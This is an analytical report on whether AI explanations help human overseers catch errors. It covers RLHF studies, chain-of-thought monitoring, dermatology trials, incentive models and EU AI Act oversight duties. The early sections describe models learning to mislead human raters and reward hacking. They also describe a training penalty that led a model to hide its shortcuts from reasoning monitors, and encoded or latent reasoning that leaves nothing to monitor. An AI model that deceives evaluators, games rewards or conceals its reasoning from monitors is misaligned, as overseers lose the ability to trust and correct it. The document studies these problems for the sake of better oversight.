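In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the result and found serious faults in the original training code. The code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the first model couldn't have worked out the answer. The second model, which scored the arguments, wasn't given the passage. Under these conditions, the first model could still learn to sound right but could hardly learn to answer correctly. In their rerun, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

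When they gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of gaming its score. They then restored the original faults while keeping the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming didn't return, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can create a reason to mislead, but think the original figures are probably much too high.

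That seems right as a judgment on ordinary training, but the faulty set-up does resemble one situation that matters for oversight. A scoring model that isn't given the passage is like a caseworker who rates explanations without opening the file. If the system also lacks the taxi receipts because nobody scanned them, it has no way to get approval by being right.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but made all four kinds of misleading language more common in a test of shopping advice. In a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, at about 10% for weasel words and 6% for empty rhetoric.

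### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also affect the chain of thought. A model may learn to earn a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only prints the results a test expects. Developers call this reward hacking. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training taught models to exploit hints in this way, the hints appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

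An obvious response is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google has described what happened when it did this by accident. In a small training run, which didn't contribute to any production model, a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

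- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored the run by counting those terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. It still mentioned the other 80, presumably in fewer words.

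In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a single comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

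The same could happen with rationales. If caseworkers complained every time a rationale mentioned a postcode, and the provider trained the system to avoid such complaints, the word would disappear from the rationales, but the system might go on using postcodes.

### What written reasoning can still reveal

Reasoning that leaves things out can still be useful for monitoring. Even at the end of Google's run, a reader could have found almost two-thirds of the shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, describes Google DeepMind research that found a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. This makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem without written reasoning has to write down the important steps, whereas a model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down.

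Partial faithfulness is also more useful to an auditor than to an overseer. Suppose the postcode decides 100 of the bank's refusals in a year, and the system's reasoning mentions it in 25 of them. An auditor who searches the year's records will find 25 mentions, enough to start an investigation. A loan officer who handles one of the other 75 applications will see nothing wrong. But in Anthropic's test of shortcuts learned in training, the system's reasoning mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time. At that rate, the auditor may find one mention of the postcode or none.

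Monitoring of this kind works only under certain conditions:

- The task has to be hard enough that the model needs to reason in writing.
- Training must not reward or penalise what the reasoning contains.
- The monitor has to read the reasoning itself, because the visible answer often omits what matters.
- The reasoning has to be in words that a reader can understand.

The last condition may become harder to meet. Young cites research showing that models can encode information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. Any reasoning a model does this way leaves no text to monitor.

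The benefits system may already fail the first condition. A modern language model needs very little reasoning to subtract taxi fares from an income and compare the result with a limit, and it needs none for a postcode to affect its decision. The caseworker can still check the arithmetic and the receipts for the retired woman's claim, but the office would do better to rerun the claim with a different postcode to find out whether hers counted against her.

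## Expertise, effort and the order of presentation

The last premise of the case for explanations is that the overseer has the skill, time and motive to check a recommendation and override it. An office could put the retired woman's taxi receipts and the travel-cost rule next to the recommendation, and the caseworker could still click "accept" without reading either. A better explanation can make checking easier, but it can't give her knowledge of the rules, more time or a reason to care about the result.

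### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

The most direct evidence on skill comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials in which people diagnosed skin photographs with an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the trials in August 2026, and the main figures in Digital Health Insights' account of the published article match those in the preprint.

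In the first trial, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was wrong about two of the moles. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction with only a confidence level, or the same prediction with a heat map, similar images or a rationale. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy, compared with judging without AI.

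| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rationales raised average accuracy the most, but they also lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

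We can roughly estimate discernment from these figures. Without AI, people were right about 70% of the time. If that held both for moles the AI got right and for moles it got wrong, people given a bare prediction overrode 55% of the wrong predictions and 22% of the right ones, while people also given a rationale overrode 49% and 17%. Discernment (d') is then about 0.9 in both groups, but the threshold for overriding (c) rises from 0.33 to 0.50 with a rationale, so the rationales had a compliance effect on lay people. The estimate hardly changes if the AI's mistakes fell on harder moles.

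The rationales were also unfaithful by design, because one model made the prediction and another, GPT-4V, was shown the photograph and had to justify that prediction whether it was right or wrong. For a harmless mole that the first model had labelled a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." According to Xu and colleagues, the rationales rarely included invented symptoms but often cited features that were only partly present. GPT-4V was also instructed to list only reasons it was certain of, which may have made it sound more confident than a real product would.

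### Did the doctors catch the errors?

The second trial gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise the AI's mistakes.

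The trial doesn't establish that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. A physician who drops a wrong diagnosis of eczema for the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease has followed bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change. To find out whether the physicians resisted its errors, we would need to know how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

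There is better evidence that they were cautious. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, so they ranked at most 42% of the AI's right diagnoses first. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often added the AI's answer lower on the list. This caution protects patients from the AI's errors, but here it also left a lot of good advice unused.

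Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for a prediction with a rationale. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the 95% range for the effect of adding a rationale runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. This result is too uncertain to justify removing rationales in hospitals.

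Rationales did have one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. A clinic could therefore send the cases its physicians felt unsure about to a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The deferential share was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and also lower among people who knew more about skin disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

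The measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and would be counted as deferential. People who are better at diagnosis will therefore seem less deferential even if they rely on the AI just as much. This also affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, from which the researchers concluded that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but part of the pattern follows from how deference was defined.

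Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with a plain AI prediction (p = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was small and may not have come from catching more of the AI's errors. The radiologists described earlier were also working in their own field, but they caught no more of GPT-4's errors when they saw its reasoning.

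Knowledge probably makes some difference, but these trials don't show how much protection it gives. The caseworker also has much more to lose by following the system than the physicians did, because on her own she would have correctly decided 12 of the 20 claims it got wrong.

### Answering before seeing the AI

If people use an explanation to form an opinion, one remedy is to have them form the opinion before they see the explanation. The caseworker would read the retired woman's file, record "pay" or "refuse", and only then see the system's recommendation and explanation. If the recommendation differed from her decision, she would know that one of the two was wrong, and she could compare her own reasons with the system's.

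Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the order of presentation in both trials. Half of the participants diagnosed each photograph themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with the answer hidden, so that both groups made two decisions.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate (95% range −1.7 to +2.6), and physicians who answered first were 2 points less accurate (−9.1 to +5.0).

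The results on deference are less clear. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author as saying that people who saw the AI's answer first became more deferential, even if they were physicians. In the preprint, the share of lay people who deferred fully was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, and the share of physicians who saw rationales and deferred fully was 19 points higher. But when the researchers compared the two orders separately for each kind of explanation and adjusted for people's backgrounds, none of the differences was significant.

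For lay people, testing each kind separately may be too strict, because all four differences were in the same direction, were about the same size and came from different people. Combining them gives an increase of about 9 points, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 15, so seeing the AI first probably made lay people more deferential. It didn't lower their final accuracy, perhaps because they also accepted more of the AI's right answers, which outnumbered its wrong ones five to one. For physicians, the combined increase is about 8 points but could be chance, and the measure of deference is poor for them anyway.

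"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they accept an answer. The best-known test of them is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. *To Trust or to Think* reports an experiment with 199 people that tested three designs, which asked people to answer first, made them wait for the AI's answer, or showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

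The time it takes to answer first is a more serious obstacle than its unpopularity. If the caseworker needs ten minutes to decide a claim herself, answering first on all 100 claims takes almost 17 hours, and the system no longer saves her any time. An office might instead require a first answer only when the system is about to recommend refusal, but the caseworkers would soon work out that the request meant a refusal recommendation was coming. Zewe describes a gentler version for doctors, in which the doctor makes a first guess and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

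Most laboratory studies of reliance ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation, whereas offices usually show the recommendation straight away. If answering first makes people less deferential, those studies underestimate how often office staff accept wrong recommendations.

### People who don't open the explanation

The dermatology trials put the explanation on the screen, but when people have to ask for one, many don't. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and decided how to divide a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them.

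Some participants seem to have avoided the explanations on purpose. Chan paid some of them more if the borrowers repaid, which gave them a reason to favour the safer borrower. These participants were keener than others to see the scores and less keen to see the explanations, especially when they knew an explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants on neutral pay. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared.

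This means that even if the bank's system faithfully reported that an applicant's postcode had counted against them, a loan officer with a repayment target would have a reason not to look at the explanation.

People also misjudge when an explanation would help. In a second experiment, the AI had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew to disregard the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through this reasoning, by 23.7%.

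The caseworker could make the same mistake. Once she has noticed the taxi receipts, she may feel that she understands the claim and doesn't need the rationale. But because she knows about the receipts, she could tell from the words "no deductible expenses" in the rationale that the system had missed them.

### Who feels responsible

An explanation could also make people less motivated to check by making the decision feel like the system's. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. People answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI most. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

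Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the results. People who thought it more transparent tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible. Those who held it responsible were more likely to have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause overreliance by raising trust and shifting responsibility to the AI.

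The randomised part of the experiment gives this only weak support. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but their correlation was only 0.10 with felt responsibility and 0.105 with harmful changes of mind. With 200 people, correlations that small could easily arise by chance. The rest of the chain relates questionnaire answers to each other or to earlier behaviour. People who suspected that the AI had misled them might blame it afterwards, which would produce the same pattern even if they had lost no motivation.

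The idea is still worth testing properly, because the remedies would be easy to implement. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to give a reason when they change an answer to match the AI's, but they tested neither remedy. The second may not help much on its own, because the data analysts described earlier sincerely repeated the AI agent's arguments as their own reasons.

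### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

The evidence for warnings is better. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common, so people could see the answer themselves. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours.

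In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The first group overrode 87% of the wrong recommendations, the second 80%, and the uninformed group 71%. The difference between the first group and the uninformed group was statistically significant only in the second half of the wrong recommendations, by which time the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The first two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that an office should quote an error rate instead of an accuracy rate.

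A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read the warning overrode 83% of the wrong recommendations, while those who didn't read it overrode about 70%.

In both experiments, warned and unwarned people made about equally few mistakes on the pictures the AI had diagnosed correctly. So, unlike most of the explanations discussed so far, the warnings didn't simply change how readily people accepted the AI's answers. They made people look at the pictures, where they could see the answer, but a caseworker who looked at a complicated file might still miss the error.

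The uninformed students in the first experiment seem to have followed the AI despite knowing roughly how often it was wrong. They later guessed that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either other group's guess.

Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and had people diagnose more pictures alone. In the second experiment, unwarned people still got about 28% of the troublesome pictures wrong, while people who had read the warning got about 14% wrong. The unwarned people had learned to make the AI's mistake themselves. Such learning is a problem for any scheme that relies on people answering first. After a few months with a system that ignores travel costs, the caseworker may ignore them too, and her first answer will then match the system's wrong one.

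A third experiment added a group without AI, and that group made fewer errors than the people who had the AI's help, even those who had been warned. The warnings in these experiments also appeared only at the start of a short session, and a notice that staff see every morning may soon lose its effect.

### Why rarer errors make checking harder to pay for

People's effort depends on the system as well as on the warning. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The most accurate policy in their study was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with its predictions. Under that policy, however, nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes.

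Cutting effort is reasonable when a system is nearly always right. Under the cost-benefit model from the maze experiments, checks have to get quicker as errors get rarer to stay worthwhile. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that careful oversight becomes more expensive for employers to motivate as AI gets more reliable, so an organisation may give it up even when people and AI together would do best.

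*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out the mathematics. An AI makes an error with probability *p*. A worker chooses an amount of effort *e*, which costs her c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final decision is therefore wrong with this probability:

- Chance of a wrong decision = p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the caseworker either checks a claim or doesn't. A check takes effort that she values at $2 and catches 80% of errors. The office finds out later whether each decision was right and pays her a bonus if it was.

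1. If she accepts the recommendation without checking, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − p.
2. If she checks, she earns it with probability 1 − 0.2p, because she misses only a fifth of the errors.
3. Checking therefore raises her chance of a bonus by 0.8p.
4. She will check only if the bonus × 0.8p is more than $2, so the bonus has to exceed $2 / 0.8p.

As *p* shrinks, the bonus has to grow. The office pays it on almost every claim, because almost every decision is right whether or not she checks. The table assumes that a wrong decision causes $1,000 of harm.

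| System's error rate | Harm that a check prevents, per claim | Bonus needed for each right decision | Cost to the office, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $160 | $12.50 | $12.00 |
| 5% | $40 | $50 | $49.50 |
| 1% | $8 | $250 | $249.50 |

In every row, $2 of effort prevents more than $2 of harm, so the caseworker ought to check. But at an error rate of 5%, the office would have to pay $49.50 to prevent $40 of harm, so it would do better to pay no bonus and let the errors through. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves the general result that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

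The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational manager might respond. The organisation could put off adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

The argument assumes that the office can't recover the bonuses by cutting the caseworker's basic salary and can't fine her. A fine of $250 for each missed error would give her the same motive as the $250 bonus and cost the office almost nothing, but few people would take a job on those terms. The argument also leaves out professional duty. Many caseworkers check files without a bonus because they care about the claimants. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's article claims, plausibly but without demonstrating it, that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

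Experiments, including the maze study with its larger bonuses, suggest that incentives matter. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without suitable incentives accepted the AI's recommendations even when their own judgment would have served them better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved how well people and the AI performed together. But with these bonuses, people also had to think harder and so completed fewer tasks, and they sometimes relied less on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

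A checkable explanation is a cheaper solution for the office because it lowers the cost of the check. If showing the receipts beside the rule cut that cost from $2 to 50 cents, the bonus needed at a 5% error rate would fall from $50 to $12.50, and oversight would be worth paying for again. At a 1% error rate, the bonus would still be $62.50, far more than the $8 of harm that each check prevents.

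People can also oversee a system better if they know where it makes errors. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of claims, and all of its errors fall among the 10% of claims that involve medical costs. Half of its recommendations on those claims are then wrong, so a $5 bonus would be enough to make the caseworker check them, and she could safely accept the rest. A note that the system makes more mistakes on claims that involve medical costs may therefore improve oversight more than a separate rationale for every claim.

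### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make the problem worse if they ask for permission at every step. Suppose an agent handles each claim in ten steps, such as requesting a document, updating a record or sending a notice, and the caseworker has to approve each one. She then gets 1,000 requests for the 100 claims. If 20 of the claims contain one bad step each, only 2% of the requests are bad, although the agent is no more reliable than the old system.

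Even if checking a step takes only a tenth of the effort of checking a whole claim, she needs a bonus of $12.50 per step to make checking worthwhile. That comes to $125 per claim, ten times the bonus needed for a single review at the end. Without the bonus, her best policy is to approve every request, and attaching a rationale to each one gives her ten times as much to read.

A single review at the end may come after the agent has already sent the retired woman her refusal. Matschak and colleagues, whose experiment did not involve agents, argue that users should be able to follow an agent's intermediate actions and step in before it does anything with serious consequences. At the benefits office, the agent could gather documents and do the sums without asking, then stop once, before any notice goes out, to show the caseworker what it found and what it deducted.

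## What the law asks of explanations and overseers

If the benefits office were in an EU country, it could not decide entirely for itself how to supervise its AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public and private services, such as credit scoring, among the Act's high-risk uses. According to the page, one reason for the law is that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. This concern is more about the claimant than the caseworker, and the Act deals with the two separately.

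A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a caseworker approve each recommendation. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't change the system's classification.

### What the AI Act requires

Four articles matter most for explanations and overseers. The European Commission publishes their official wording on its *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86* pages. The amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 did not change any of the four articles.

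| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with clear instructions |
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can effectively oversee while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for people whom a decision has seriously affected |

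A person can interpret an output without knowing why the system produced it. If the system shows "87%" beside a refusal, the caseworker needs to know whether this is the chance that the refusal is correct or the share of similar claims that the office refused in the past. Even then, she wouldn't know why the system recommended refusing this claim.

Under Article 13, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe any known circumstances that could make it less accurate. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". So a provider that knows its system makes more mistakes on claims with medical costs must say so, but it doesn't have to supply a rationale for each claim. That priority seems right, since the warning could tell the caseworker which claims to check. But the instructions go to the office, and she may never see them.

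Article 14 partly closes this gap. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
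- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose the two people judge independently and each catches 50% of wrong matches. Together they stop 75%, because a wrong match gets through only if both confirm it. But if each also rejects 30% of correct matches, together they stop 51% of those. If both read the same persuasive rationale, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second person adds less protection.

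Article 26 comes closest to requiring what the fourth premise of the case for explanations assumes, that the overseer has the skill, time and motive to check. It covers skill directly by requiring competence and training, but it covers time and motive only if "necessary support" includes them, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A well-trained caseworker with full authority to override could still leave the files unopened if they had to get through 100 claims by the evening.

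### Does every output need a reason?

None of these four articles requires a reason for each output, so a provider that showed rationales for only some recommendations would not automatically break the AI Act. Khanna and colleagues' criticism that laws require explanations in all cases therefore does not describe the Act well.

The Act could still require reasons for a particular system's output. If overseers couldn't interpret the output correctly without them, the provider would have to supply them or make the output understandable another way. The duty depends on what the overseer needs, so a provider could meet it by showing the travel-cost rule and the receipts instead of a paragraph of argument.

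Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and the right belongs to the person affected, not the overseer. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers such a decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

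For the retired woman, those elements would include her income, the limit and the lack of any deductions. She knows about her taxi fares, so she might notice at once what the caseworker missed.

Other laws can also require reasons. For example, California counties must give reasons in the notices they send to claimants. Such laws usually concern the office's reasons for its decision, which may differ from what led the system to its recommendation.

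### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
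| Products under EU safety laws (Annex I), such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row could exempt many systems for a long time. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy an old model in 2029 and have no duties to its loan officers under Article 26. But the benefits office is a public authority, so the 2030 deadline applies to it even if nobody changes the system.

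Medical AI may end up with different rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product-safety laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit duties under Articles 13 and 14 in those cases.

The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the article. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. A deployer could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect yet.

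One duty on training already applies to all providers and deployers, but the regulation weakened it in July 2026. They previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they have to "take measures to support" the development of that understanding, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, however, overseers of high-risk systems will have to be competent.

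### The draft standard on oversight

The Act does not define effective oversight in numbers. Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

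The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists three kinds of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has headings on reaction time and overload, two problems that Article 26 does not mention by name.

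Automation bias gets two headings, one on awareness and one on testing. The second is important because required tests could show whether overseers catch mistakes, which informing them about the bias can't. But both headings fit on one page of a roughly 29-page document, so the test may not be very detailed. The next heading covers help with interpreting outputs, and no heading in the contents mentions explanations by name.

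The final text could follow quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reports that the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to let AI standards skip the usual final vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive. They also asked for small groups of experts to finish the drafts. These changes leave outsiders less chance to object to a weak test for automation bias. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho's call for more openness in how these standards are made. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on oversight.

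According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act on 19 October 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems manage quality, not explanations or oversight.

Official guidance on oversight is also incomplete. The draft guidelines of May 2026 help providers work out whether a system is high-risk. But the blogger datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they don't explain how to meet the requirements. The amending regulation adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, alongside Articles 13 and 14. Those guidelines could settle whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file.

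### Would explanations satisfy Article 14?

A provider preparing for these rules might reason like this:

1. Article 14 requires effective oversight.
2. Explanations help people oversee AI.
3. Therefore, supplying explanations helps to satisfy Article 14.

The AAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, similarly treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information that Article 13 requires in the instructions. That is reasonable because Article 13 is about what the deployer receives, but Article 14 also depends on what people can do with that information.

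The first step is correct, but it leaves open what "effective" means. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Explanations that make the caseworker more accurate overall can still reduce the number of errors she catches, which may make her a worse safeguard. Needless overrides also harm claimants, since some take benefits away from people whom the system would have paid. A test of effectiveness should therefore count both missed errors and needless overrides, and weigh them by the harm they do.

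The second step is a claim about human behaviour that holds for some explanations but not others. People caught more errors when they could see the AI's path through a hard maze, but medical students who saw an AI's rationale did worse on the cases it got wrong. Requiring or encouraging both kinds of explanation can't make the second kind help people catch errors.

Two parts of Article 14 can conflict. The article encourages tools for interpreting a system's output, such as rationales, but rationales can also strengthen the automation bias that overseers must watch for under the same article. A provider could formally address both points by adding rationales and a warning not to trust them too much, but nobody would know whether the rationales or the warning had the larger effect.

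The conclusion therefore holds only for an explanation that improves oversight of the system in question. A provider can document that an explanation exists with a screenshot, but showing that it works takes an experiment. Most providers of systems on the Act's list will also judge their own compliance, since outside assessment of listed systems currently concerns only biometric ones, according to the amending regulation's preamble.

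A provider could also argue that Article 14 only requires it to make oversight possible, so the office is to blame if a caseworker has an override button and doesn't press it. The wording gives this some support, since overseers must be "enabled" to do the five things. But oversight must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider can hardly call automatic acceptance unforeseeable when the Act names it as a risk.

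### A duty to be aware of bias

It is unusual for a statute to name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what follows from this and find three problems:

- The Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although the design of a system and the setting in which people use it can both cause the bias.
- Authorities will find it hard to enforce a duty about what people are aware of.
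- Awareness may not be enough, so the law should perhaps regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

The benefits office illustrates the first problem. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office sets the daily quota, and a caseworker in a hurry may accept recommendations regardless of the warning.

An inspector could check that the caseworker attended a training course. That would show someone had told her about automation bias, but not that she still thought of it while reviewing her sixtieth claim.

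The evidence on awareness is better than the third problem might suggest. The warnings Vicente and Matute tested led people to override more wrong recommendations, so a duty to warn could do some good. But those people could see the answer in a simple picture, and the caseworker can't identify which claim contains an error just by knowing that errors occur.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for the bias. Putting the details in a standard rather than in the Act lets experts revise them when new experiments come out. It also makes the page on automation bias in the draft standard more important than its length suggests.

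### The American rule for clinical software

US law gives explanations more weight. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as an AI that reads scans.

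Software can let a doctor review the basis for its recommendation without giving a checkable explanation. The doctor might confirm that the software used the right cholesterol figure and cited a real guideline, and still not know whether it had chosen the right drug.

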